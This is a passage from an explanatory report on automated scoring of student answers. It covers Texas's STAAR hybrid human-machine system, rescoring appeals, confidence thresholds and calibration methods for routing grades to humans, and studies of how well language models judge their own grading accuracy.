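| Short answers, 2 points | 75.8% | 69.4% | 78.5% | 60.4% |
| All short answers | 84.8% | 78.9% | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essays, ideas | 64.1% | 54.4% | 67.4% | 54.1% |
| Essays, conventions | 68.9% | 55.4% | 69.7% | 53.4% |

The routing clearly works on short answers. The engine's agreement with humans is about 15 points lower on the low-confidence answers than on the random sample. Agreement between two humans also falls, by about 6 points, so some of these answers are hard for humans too. The engine matches a human more often than a second human does on the random sample, but about 6 points less often on the low-confidence answers. Sending 100 low-confidence short answers to people therefore gives roughly six more of them the score that another person would have given.

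That is a modest gain, though the true one is probably somewhat larger, because the agency's method slightly favors the engine. It compares the engine with the final human score, which an expert has sometimes corrected, but it compares the two humans with each other before any correction.

Human scoring helps even less on essays. When the engine's confidence is low, agreement between two humans drops by 12 points, and agreement between the engine and a human drops by 14 or 15. (The agency's text gives 19 for one of the two models, but its tables imply 15.) On these essays a model matches a human reader about as often as another human does, only a little more than half the time. The confidence score therefore picks out essays that are hard for people to score too. Human scoring still adds two independent readings, plus an expert when the two scores are far apart.

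The scores students receive have more possible values, so exact matches are less common. In the random sample, the engine and the humans gave the same total for ideas, out of 6, on 54% of essays, and were two or more points apart on about 10%. Among low-confidence essays, those figures were 38% and 18%. The state's standard for essays is a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Every essay question met it on the random sample, for both ideas and conventions, but only two of the 16 kappas for low-confidence essays did.

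The agency doesn't report agreement on the answers the engine kept, but its figures allow an estimate. Low-confidence answers made up about 19% of the short answers outside the other routes. If the engine matched humans on 87.1% of all short answers and 72.5% of the low-confidence ones, it matched them on about 90% of the rest. The same calculation for essays gives about 58% for ideas and 63% for conventions. These figures may be slightly too high, because the engine had trained on part of the random sample. Many of the mismatches are on answers that two people would also have scored differently.

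The engine's agreement with human scorers was similar for all the groups the agency examined: girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families and students still learning English. The gap between engine and human scores, averaged over the questions of each type, was at most 0.05 standard deviations for any group. One tenth-grade reading question missed the agreement standard for boys and for English learners. That question was difficult for the engine in general, and it was the only short-answer question in the random sample on which two humans agreed with each other more often than the engine agreed with a human.

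### How many scorers and how much money

Published figures for the reduction in human scorers differ widely. In April 2024 the agency's director of student assessment told the Tribune that Texas had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 that year. In May 2026 an agency representative told the Chronicle that the number had fallen by almost 10,000, from about 15,000. Both accounts describe a cut of roughly two thirds, but from different starting numbers. The first was a forecast, and the two may not cover the same set of tests, but neither source explains the difference.

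A cut of two thirds is plausible. Having people score every reading and language arts answer in spring 2024 would have taken about 14.5 million readings under the state's rules for second readings. The answers routed to people needed about 4 million, or 72% fewer.

The agency's two savings figures measure different things. In 2024 it gave a saving of $15 million to $20 million a year, which is how much more it would have spent if humans had scored the redesigned tests. The $9.8 million it gave in 2026 is a net saving between 2023 and 2024, presumably after paying for the engine. The lower figure is the better guide to what the state saved.

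### What the Dallas appeals can and can't show

School districts had doubts about the engine from its first use in December 2023, when the number of zeros on written answers rose. The agency said the engine wasn't the cause. Many of the students were retaking the test after a low score, and under the new scoring guide an answer could earn a zero even if it addressed the question. A group of districts later sued the state over the scoring.

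A district or parent can ask for a human to rescore an answer. The fee is $50, which the state waives if the score goes up, and the score can't go down. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a reprint from *The Dallas Morning News*, reports that Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35% came back higher. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 answers had gone up. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests in 2025, 85% rose and nearly 40% gained 4 points or more out of 10.

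These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate, because Dallas didn't choose the tests at random. A district pays for every failed appeal, so it sends in the answers whose scores look too low, not the ones that look too high. Suppose human graders would raise the scores of 100 essays out of 1,000 and lower the scores of another 100 by the same amount. If teachers pick out 50 essays that look underscored and 30 of them go up, the success rate is 60%, even though only 10% of all the essays had too low a score and the engine's average was exactly right.

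The statewide numbers are what one would expect if districts send in their most promising tests first and have fewer of them left as requests increase. In 2025, about 28% of some 21,600 tests had changed scores by late July, when the agency was still reviewing requests. Requests tripled to 64,489 in 2026, as Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, and more than 13,300 scores rose, or about 21%.

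Ordinary variation between scorers would produce many increases even if districts didn't choose essays carefully. In the spring 2024 random sample, the human total for ideas differed from the engine's on 46% of essays, but the averages were nearly equal. So if a district had submitted essays at random, about a fifth would have gained at least a point for ideas alone. Human scores vary too, and they made up 42% of the scores that rose in 2026, although humans score only about a quarter of answers. Humans get the unusual and borderline answers, so this doesn't show that they are worse than the engine. A fair comparison would need the number of appeals against each kind of score.

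In July 2025 a Texas court rejected the districts' case. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. This is correct, but it would apply equally to the human scores that the state uses to check the engine.

The third-grade results are harder to explain by selection and chance. In spring 2024 the engine and human scorers differed by two or more points on ideas for only 7% of third-grade essays, so gains of 4 points on so many tests are far outside the earlier pattern. About 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded across the state, not just in Dallas. Either the engine did badly on that year's question, or schools were unusually good at finding the essays it had scored wrongly. The random sample from 2025 could show which, because nobody picked those essays for their chances on appeal.

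Cave (2026), in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a post for a Texas teachers' association, pointed out that about half of third-graders got zero on the essay and that none got 9 or 10. Low scores alone don't show that the engine is at fault, because in 2024 human readers gave full marks for ideas to only 2% of the third-grade essays in the random sample. But the human readers were more generous than the engine on conventions, giving full marks to 16% of essays compared with the engine's 9%.

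### Rescoring essays just below a boundary

At one Dallas high school, appeals raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests in 2025, and seven students went from failing English to passing. The extra points mattered less for the other 15. The engine's confidence score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the answer, not on the student's total.

Texas now automatically rescores an essay when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level, a rule that began with the December 2025 tests, according to a bulletin from the Texas Education Agency (2026). People do the rescoring, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, and districts get a report with the old and new scores. Students get the rescore without having to appeal and without their district risking $50.

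This routes essays by the consequences of an error rather than by the machine's confidence. The opening section's example treated a wrong grade as ten times as bad as the expense of a human grade, which put the threshold at 0.90. An essay that the machine has a 95% chance of scoring correctly stays with the machine. If an error that denies a student a pass is five times as serious, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the same essay goes to a human.

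A student who scores one point below a boundary gets another reading, but a student who just clears it because of a generous score doesn't. Human and engine scores differ often enough that a noticeable share of the first group will move up through scoring variation alone, while nobody in the second group will move down. Pass rates will therefore rise slightly even if students write no better. One can defend this on the ground that wrongly failing a student does more harm than wrongly passing one, but if the aim were accuracy, the state would rescore essays on both sides of the boundary.

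### The test that replaces STAAR

As of late 2026, Texas still uses the engine and has humans score about a quarter of the written answers. In September 2026, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students after experts reviewed typed words and phrases, but The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had scored none of those typed responses.

STAAR will run for the last time in the 2026–27 school year. House Bill 8, which the governor signed in September 2025, replaces it with three shorter tests a year, called the Student Success Tool. The bill's provisions on scoring writing neither require nor forbid machine scoring. They do require the state to involve classroom teachers in setting grading standards, to accept requests for rescoring, and to rescore automatically when one more point on the writing would lift a student to the next level. The agency introduced automatic rescoring about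 two years early. A separate bill in 2025 would have banned using AI to score written answers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*, the new tests would keep the hybrid model, with at least a quarter of answers going to humans.

Texas will have much less writing to score. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says each end-of-year reading test will have a single essay, and the English II test will end. Students will write the essay in the first half of April, and results are due two business days after testing closes at the end of May, which leaves more than a month for scoring. At the 2024 numbers, having two people read every essay would take about 5.5 million readings, roughly three times the number of essay readings the hybrid system needed that spring.

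## Short answers: setting the threshold to meet a quality target

Texas fixes the share of answers that go to humans and accepts the resulting accuracy. A school can instead decide how much error it will tolerate and let the machine grade as many answers as that limit allows. Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) developed this method for short exam answers in *Balancing Cost and Quality*. It grew out of Funayama (2020), *Preventing Critical Scoring Errors in Short Answer Scoring with Confidence Estimation*, which found that the machine could grade up to about half of the answers with no critical errors if it kept only the answers whose scores it was confident in.

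### From a tolerated error to a threshold

The procedure needs a development set, meaning answers that humans have graded but that the machine hasn't trained on.

1. Train the machine on other human-graded answers.
2. Have it grade the development set and record its confidence in each grade.
3. Decide the largest acceptable error for the exam as a whole.
4. For each possible threshold, keep the machine's grades at or above it, replace the rest with human grades, and calculate the remaining error.
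5. Choose the threshold that keeps the most machine grades without exceeding the acceptable error.
6. Apply it to new answers, and have humans grade everything below it.

Funayama and colleagues measure error as the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the machine's mark and the correct one, taken over all answers. The table shows an invented development set of 200 answers, 24 of which the machine gets wrong by one mark each.

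| Threshold | Answers the machine keeps | Wrong grades among them | RMSE over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 140 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 180 | 14 | 0.26 |
| none | 200 | 24 | 0.35 |

A school that tolerates an RMSE of 0.12 must use the 0.95 threshold, and the machine then grades half of the answers. If the school tolerates 0.16, it can lower the threshold to 0.90, and the machine then grades 70%.

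The researchers tested the method on ten English-language questions and 17 questions from a Japanese exam company, using BERT, a language model from 2018. They tried four error targets, from 0.04 to 0.16, and in most settings the error on new answers was close to the target. The share of answers the machine could grade alone depended heavily on the question, though the paper plots these shares without stating the numbers. At the strictest target, the share was twice as large for questions with above-average agreement between two human graders as for the other questions.

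On the questions where human graders agreed less, the actual error was below the target. The researchers attribute this to wrong human grades in the development set. When the machine was confident and right but the human grade was wrong, the procedure counted the machine's grade as an error and set a stricter threshold than necessary. They suggest having a human recheck the development answers where the machine confidently disagrees with the human grade.

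The target covers the whole exam, and the calculation treats human grades as perfect. In the table, the 0.95 threshold gives an RMSE of 0.10 over all 200 answers but 0.14 over the 100 that the machine grades. A school that wants to promise every student an error of at most 0.12 would have to apply the target to the machine-graded answers alone, and no threshold in the table would meet it.

### Temperature scaling

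In March 2026 the Stockholm University group released *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a system that combines a threshold with calibration and retraining. It is built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model that a university can run on its own computers. CHiLLER, the system in this report's opening example, is the successor to CHiL(L)Grader.

CHiL(L)Grader calculates a log-likelihood z for each possible grade, a number that is higher the more plausible the model finds that grade. It then turns these numbers into probabilities:

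P(g) = exp(z_g / T) / Σ exp(z_h / T)

The sum runs over all possible grades h. T is the temperature, one positive number used for the whole exam. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence by pulling the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

Suppose the log-likelihoods for 0, 1 and 2 marks are −4, −1 and −2. The table shows the results at three temperatures, two of which the researchers found on real collections of answers.

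| Temperature | Probability of 0 marks | Probability of 1 mark | Probability of 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 1.816 (engineering answers) | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.337 (data mining answers) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The grade is 1 mark at all three temperatures, because dividing the log-likelihoods by a positive number doesn't change which one is highest. But with a threshold of 0.60, the answer goes to a teacher at a temperature of 1.816, while the machine grades it alone at the other two.

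The researchers choose the temperature by trying values from 0.1 to 2.0 on human-graded answers and keeping the one with the lowest expected calibration error. To calculate this error, they group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If one band has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of the grades are right, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.65 and 50% of the grades are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

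Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.270 to 0.094 on data mining answers and from 0.097 to 0.046 on engineering answers. On school science answers it barely changed, from 0.089 to 0.084. The best temperature for data mining answers was far below 1, which means the model's confidence in its grades had been too low, even though the paper describes models of this type as heavily overconfident.

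A school that finds its threshold by Funayama's procedure hardly needs temperature scaling. Changing the temperature barely changes how the answers rank by confidence, so the procedure would choose a different threshold but send nearly the same answers to a human. Calibration matters when a school sets the threshold as a probability, as in the cost rule of the opening section, or reuses it for another exam.

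### Results on three collections of answers

According to the paper's summary, CHiL(L)Grader graded 35% to 65% of responses on three datasets at "expert-level quality", defined as a QWK of at least 0.80. The detailed results are weaker. The table shows the main ones, each after at least one round of retraining.

| Answers | Round | Share the machine kept | QWK on kept answers | QWK on routed answers |
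|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining (DAMI) | 1 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| School science (SciEntsBank) | 1 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| School science | 2 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| School science | 3 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| Engineering (EngSAF), threshold 0.50 | 3 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.80 | 3 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

Only the data mining answers and the engineering answers at the higher threshold reached 0.80, at coverages of 35% and 45%, while the school science answers never did. The range of 35% to 65% is partly the researchers' choice, because they looked for thresholds that kept coverage roughly within it.

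The paper describes two ways of choosing the threshold, in different passages. One is to pick the highest threshold that meets a quality target, which would leave the machine with the fewest answers of any qualifying threshold. The other is to pick whichever of five thresholds gives the best QWK at a practical coverage. Neither is Funayama's rule, which automates as much grading as the target allows. For engineering, the paper reports results at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80 on the same test answers. These show the trade-off between coverage and quality, but don't test whether a target set in advance would be met.

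The routing itself worked well on the data mining exam. On questions worth 5 to 10 marks, the machine's grades were off by an average of 0.7 marks on the 46 answers it kept and 2.2 marks on the 85 it routed to the teacher. The paper's headline gap of 0.347 in QWK between kept and routed answers comes from this dataset alone. The machine had graded 69 of the 85 routed answers wrongly, so only 16 were routed unnecessarily. But its grades on five of the 46 kept answers were off by more than one mark, which a student might not regard as expert-level grading.

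### Retraining on teachers' corrections

After each batch, CHiL(L)Grader is retrained on the grades teachers give to the answers routed to them. For each question with corrections, the system adds answers to the three most similar questions from its original training data, because retraining on the corrections alone could make the model worse at grading everything else. It then adjusts only a small set of added weights and finds a new temperature.

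The added old answers are essential. When the researchers retrained a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, without them, its QWK fell from 0.863 on one batch to 0.025 on the next, barely better than chance. A smaller Llama model's QWK collapsed even with the old answers.

These experiments simulated teachers' corrections using the grades the answers already had, so the results don't reflect any mistakes teachers might make while reviewing.

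On the data mining exam, most of the improvement after retraining probably came from the machine keeping fewer answers, not from better grading. QWK on the kept answers in the second batch rose from 0.458 to 0.882, but the retrained machine kept only 35.1% of that batch at the same threshold of 0.40. It had kept 97.7% of the first batch of 130, which left only about three corrections to learn from.

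The results by type of question support this. On new answers to questions from the training data, QWK rose from 0.705 to 0.719 after the round of retraining, while the share of exactly correct grades fell from 41.6% to 30.3%. On entirely new questions, QWK rose more, from 0.365 to 0.474, but this result comes from only 42 answers, and the QWK is still far below the 0.80 target.

School science was a harder test, because every test question was new to the model. Over three rounds, QWK on the kept answers fell from 0.764 to 0.410, then rose to 0.715. The researchers attribute the drop to a temporary change in the questions or answers. A school using the system would have released the third batch of grades before finding out about the drop.

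CHiL(L)Grader recalibrates by finding a new temperature from the answers it has just accepted, and it needs their true grades to calculate the calibration error. The experiments had those grades, but in a live exam nobody would have graded the accepted answers, so a teacher would need to grade a sample of them.

### CHiLLER: calibrating again for each exam

CHiLLER, from November 2026, deals with this problem by having the teacher grade part of the new exam first. In its test on the Spring 2025 data mining exam, it used 657 graded answers to adapt the model and another 139 to set the temperature. With a temperature from earlier years, the model had been overconfident, whereas CHiL(L)Grader had been underconfident on data mining answers. The course alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

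Raikote and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.50 before looking at the test answers, so their result is a fairer test than the engineering comparison above. A threshold of 0.45 would have sent the teacher 19 answers instead of 29 and caught eight of the twelve large errors instead of nine. But 43 of the exam's 45 questions appeared in the test, and the model had adapted to graded answers from the same exam, so the test provides little evidence about questions without any graded answers.

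Adapting the model took 16 minutes on one graphics processor, grading all 976 answers took under four minutes, and writing feedback for the routed answers took just under an hour. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would have cost only $0.58 for the grading and $0.91 for the feedback, so the main reasons to run a local model are to keep student answers at the university and to be able to retrain the model.

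The teacher's time is a much larger burden. At a minute per answer, grading the first 796 answers would take over 13 hours. The exam had only about 22 answers per question, so those 796 made up most of its answers. A larger class would benefit more. If 796 graded answers were still enough and the machine graded 84% of the rest alone, it would grade about half of an exam with 2,000 answers and 70% of one with 5,000.

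Even with fresh calibration, a threshold can't catch a confident mistake like the full marks for an answer that asked for them.

### Why a threshold can fail on new questions

Funayama's thresholds still worked on new answers to the same questions. Bexte and colleagues tested whether a threshold could also carry over to new questions, so that a teacher who writes new ones every year could keep last year's threshold. Their grader compares an answer with a few graded examples, copies the grade of the most similar one and uses the similarity as its confidence. They set a quality target and looked for the lowest threshold that would reach it on each question in five collections, including a German university's statistics exams.

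These thresholds varied so much from question to question that the researchers could not recommend a general range for new questions. On many questions, humans had to grade over half of the answers. The grader had only five examples per grade, so a better grader might require less human work. But it wouldn't necessarily make the thresholds more alike, because a confidence of 0.80 can still correspond to different levels of accuracy on different questions.

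Suppose that with a confidence threshold of 0.80, the machine grades 600 of 1,000 answers to last year's questions and gets 95% of them right. On this year's questions, 600 answers may again meet the threshold, but the machine may grade only 80% of them correctly. The teacher still has 400 answers to grade, so she can't tell from her workload that the machine's errors have risen from 30 to 120.

A threshold can give lower accuracy on later answers even when the questions stay the same. Li and colleagues found that routing answers with a confidence of 0.68 or less to a human gave 80.1% accuracy on their development answers, but 76.3% on later answers to the same nine physics questions. The average student score was lower in the later set, and their grader was less reliable on wrong and partly correct answers than on fully correct ones. A rule that also considered the machine's predicted grade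 and its record on each question was more stable, with 77.8% accuracy on the development answers and 78.0% on the later ones. But when they tuned this rule to match human accuracy, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.9%.

The procedure picks the lowest threshold that passes on the development set, but that threshold may have passed only because the machine happened to make few grading errors on those answers. A school can guard against this by leaving a margin below the tolerated error or by checking the threshold on another graded sample.

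To set a threshold again for new questions, the teacher needs to grade a random sample of all the answers before seeing how the machine sorts them. The sample size depends on the target. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of the kept grades are wrong, the teacher would have to check 59 kept grades and find no errors. If the machine keeps 60% of answers, the teacher would have to grade about 98 randomly chosen answers to get 59 that the machine keeps.

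Few classes are large enough to do this for every question. The Stockholm teacher had about 22 answers per question, so she or he could grade all of them and still not reach 59. Pooling the questions provides enough answers, but then the target holds only on average. The machine could grade one question much worse than the others and still meet the target.

### Youden's index or a tolerated error

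Some systems choose a threshold without setting an error target. Zehner, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Down the Cascades of Omethi*, tested the Omethi grading system on 3.8 million short answers in eleven languages from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Omethi first looks for matches with known answers, then tries language models, and sends what remains to humans. According to Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Omethi chooses its confidence threshold by maximising Youden's index, a measure originally used to rate medical tests.

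For routing, the index can be written as:

J = share of right grades kept + share of wrong grades routed − 1

In the invented example of 200 answers, the machine gets 176 right and 24 wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, it keeps 98 of the right grades (56%) and sends 22 of the wrong ones (92%) to humans, so Youden's index (J) is 0.47. At 0.90, it keeps 77% of the right grades and sends 79% of the wrong ones to humans, so J is 0.56, the highest in the table. If the school picks the threshold with the highest J, 0.90, humans grade 40 fewer answers than at 0.95, but five wrong grades remain instead of two. The RMSE is then 0.16, above the school's limit of 0.12.

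The reason is that the index has its own built-in price for errors. Let R be the number of right machine grades and W the number of wrong ones. Routing one more answer raises J by 1/W if the machine's grade is wrong and lowers it by 1/R if it is right. If p is the probability that the grade is right, routing the answer raises J on average when

(1 − p)/W > p/R, which is the same as p < R/(R + W).

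R/(R + W) is the machine's overall accuracy. If its confidence is well calibrated, a machine that grades 95% of answers correctly gets a threshold of 0.95, and one that grades 60% correctly gets a threshold of 0.60. A worse machine therefore gets a lower threshold, which lets more doubtful grades stand. Under the cost rule, these thresholds would make sense if a wrong grade cost 20 times as much as a human grade for the good machine but only 2.5 times as much for the bad one. But the harm a wrong grade does to a student doesn't depend on the machine's overall accuracy.

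*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which is about detecting machine-written text, likewise notes that a Youden threshold doesn't aim for a particular error rate. Teachers also still have to grade a development set to choose the threshold. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's index for choosing thresholds, but points out that this takes labelled data separate from the test data. Cong and colleagues propose a related compromise, a threshold that jointly maximises accuracy and the reduction in human work. It wouldn't fix the final error rate either.

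Omethi reduced manual scoring by 71% on average. Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.804 on the answers it scored itself and 0.957 with the human-scored answers included. That gap would matter a lot in a school exam, but it matters less for PISA, which reports results for countries, not individual students. Random errors largely cancel out in country results, although errors that are more common in one language than another would not.

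## Can a language model tell which of its grades are wrong?

Texas and the Stockholm team built their confidence scores using answers that people had already graded. Many teachers don't have these and would give a general-purpose language model only the question, the mark scheme and the student's answer. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a model used this way.

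The study tested seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It used long chemistry answers from RiceChem, short school science answers from SciEntsBank and answers of about ten words on electric circuits from Beetle. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer satisfied a particular item in the mark scheme. About 69% to 78% of these verdicts were right, depending on the collection and the size of the model.

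### One answer, three confidence scores

Suppose a question asks why a bulb goes out when someone opens a switch, and the mark scheme requires the student to say that the circuit is no longer complete. A student writes, "The electricity can't reach the bulb." The teacher would reject this because it doesn't mention the circuit, but the model accepts it.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a whole number from 1 to 10 along with its verdict. The software then subtracts 1 and divides by 9, so a reported 9 becomes 8/9, or 0.89.

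Another way to measure confidence is to have the model grade the answer five times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it reaches the same verdict, though this costs five times as much as grading once. If four of the verdicts are yes and one is no, the final verdict is yes and the confidence is 0.80.

The third method uses token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software adds up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and similar variants at the point where the model gives its verdict. If "yes" has a probability of 0.93 and "Yes" has 0.04, the confidence is 0.97. The Stockholm grader calculates its confidence this way. The method needs only one run, but companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal these probabilities.

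With a threshold of 0.85, repeated grading would send this answer to the teacher, but the other two methods would accept the wrong grade.

### Good calibration and good sorting

The table averages the results over the three collections. "Small" models have up to 20 billion parameters and "large" ones have at least 70 billion. The sorting score, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence values would score 0.50 on average, and perfect sorting would score 1.

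| Source of confidence | Calibration error, small models | Calibration error, large models | Sorting score, small models | Sorting score, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Repeated grading | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Of the three methods, self-reported confidence was the best calibrated on every collection, for both sizes of model. But the large models' self-reported confidence was still off by 14 percentage points on average, and all three methods were only modestly better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

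For routing, how well a confidence score sorts right grades from wrong ones matters more than its calibration, because temperature scaling can correct poor calibration but not poor sorting. Among large models, token probability sorted slightly better than self-reported confidence, though it had the worst calibration. It also produced the study's highest sorting score, 0.73, for one model on the school science answers. Self-reported confidence is better for a teacher who has to take the numbers at face value.

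The best-calibrated model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a calibration error of 0.10 and a sorting score of 0.67. Varying how long it reasoned before answering changed its calibration error by less than 0.01 on each collection.

### Most scores are near the top of the scale

Eighty-six percent of the self-reported and token-probability scores were above 0.8. When the model graded each answer five times, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, split four to one on 6.1%, and split three to two on 4.5%.

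A threshold is hard to use with these scores because nearly all the answers are tied at 1. A majority of five runs is at least three, or 0.60, so a threshold of 0.50 sends no answers to the teacher. A threshold of 0.70 sends 4.5%, and one of 0.90 sends about 10.5%. Any threshold that sends more than that sends every answer, so a teacher with time to grade 30% of them can't use the score to choose which 30%.

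The unanimous verdicts were not very reliable either. About a quarter of all verdicts were wrong, and even if every split vote had been wrong, roughly one in six unanimous verdicts would have been wrong too. So when Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used repeated grading to find a set of verdicts with at most 10% errors, they could leave almost none to the machine.

Self-reported confidence has a milder form of the same problem. The paper describes it as continuous, but the models reported whole numbers from 1 to 10 and mostly used the highest few. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 would send every answer with a reported 9 to the teacher. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the scores a particular model gives, since 0.80 may be low for one model and high for another.

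With errors limited to 5%, GPT-OSS-120B could grade only 11.5% of the school science answers alone. The highest share for any model was 19.5%, which would still leave a teacher to grade about four-fifths of the answers.

### When repeated grading works better

Cong and colleagues found a different ranking. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, on 4,562 of the school science answers. After they used a tenth of the answers to correct the calibration of each method's confidence scores, repeated grading had the lowest calibration error, at 0.029, compared with 0.051 for self-reported confidence and 0.096 for token probability.

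The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw confidence scores, which are much too high when they come from repeated grading. Correcting them with graded answers removes most of that error. Cong and colleagues also varied the randomness from run to run, which may have made disagreement between runs more informative. Both studies found that token probability was the worst calibrated overall.

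Cong and colleagues got much better results by adding information about the students' answers. Their software groups similar answers and checks how mixed the human grades are within each group. A new answer is riskier to grade if similar answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A statistical model combines this measure of how mixed the grades are with the three confidence scores and the length of the answer.

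When this system sent 40% of answers to humans, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with 70% when the machine graded everything. At those rates, the machine would misgrade about 30 of every 100 answers. The 40 sent to humans would include about 24 of those, and the other 16 would not have needed review. The researchers treat mixed grades within a group as a sign that the answers are ambiguous, but a group can also be mixed because the software misses a decisive word. For example, it may put "the current rises" and "the current falls" in the same group, though a teacher could easily tell which is right.

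Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, tested 14 ways of measuring disagreement across five runs, using 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Entropy, which reflects the whole spread of grades and not just the most common one, performed best on average. If five runs give 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 marks, the entropy is 0.67, and if they give 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.95, although three runs agree in both cases. The ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models, so a measure that works on one exam may not be the best for the next.

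Grading each answer several times can also help identify wrong grades. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025), three small models graded 46 students' answers to 130 programming questions, 20 times each. Low agreement between runs pointed to wrong scores, and sending those answers to humans cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%, according to the published version of the study (2026). Pooling the three models' scores made this check more accurate.

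The study simulated the human regrading somewhat generously, because the replacement scores came from the same four graders whose most common score counted as correct. Korthals and colleagues also warn that the method fails if a model always gives the same score, because there is then no disagreement to measure. When they repeated the analysis with larger models, they found that GPT-5 might not need human oversight at all. That may hold for introductory programming exercises with fixed deductions for each mistake, but it didn't hold for the essays described below.

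A simple check can sometimes catch a grading error that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) flagged solutions that had a correct final answer but didn't get full marks. This check works even if the model gives the same wrong grade every time.

### Machine errors and human disagreements

A model can give the same grade on every run but justify it differently. Semantic entropy measures how much its explanations differ in meaning. In *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote six short explanations for each of 2,750 school answers. Two explanations went into the same group if each implied the other. If p_j is the share of explanations in group j, the semantic entropy is:

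H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

For the answer about the bulb, suppose three of the six explanations say that the student understands why the current stopped, two say that the answer leaves out the circuit, and one says that it is too vague. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so H is 1.01. If all six made the same point, H would be 0.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy predicts disagreement between the two people who had scored each answer, not whether it predicts a wrong grade. The correlation was weak, at 0.17, so semantic entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in human disagreement. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English, and practically zero in science and English language arts. For one answer about koalas and pandas, the six explanations fell into four groups although the human scorers agreed completely. For another about stretching plastics, all the explanations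 made the same point although the scorers disagreed.

Li, Filippov and colleagues compared 14 measures for telling a model's right grades from its wrong ones. Semantic entropy had the lowest average ranking, below simpler measures. On the two collections they examined closely, other ways of comparing explanations worked better than counting grades for the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, but not for the least accurate one. Explanations may therefore become a better guide to errors as models improve.

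Machine errors and disagreements among teachers need different remedies. If every teacher would reject the answer about the bulb, sending it to any of them corrects the machine's mistake. But if half would accept it, the machine's grade is only replaced with one person's opinion, and a clearer mark scheme would help more.

Most tests of a machine's confidence compare its grade with only one human grade per answer, so they can't show whether a low-confidence answer is hard only for the machine or for people too. Texas could check this because two people scored many of the same answers, and the essays its machine graded with low confidence were mostly hard for people too.

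### University essays: consistent marks that were often wrong

In May 2026, OpRaise, a research project led from Cambridge, published *AI in University Assessment*. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three universities. They chose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then compared a weighted average of the three models' marks with each essay's official mark out of 100.

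| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The university's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that the models matched the human degree class around half the time. That figure is the average of the three universities' match rates. If every essay counts equally, the rate is about 44%, because most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan.

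The models gave middling marks to nearly everything. Essays that a human marked at 75, a solid first-class mark, got several points less on average from every model, and essays marked at 50 got several points more. Stretching the models' marks away from the middle would restore the spread but also magnify the errors.

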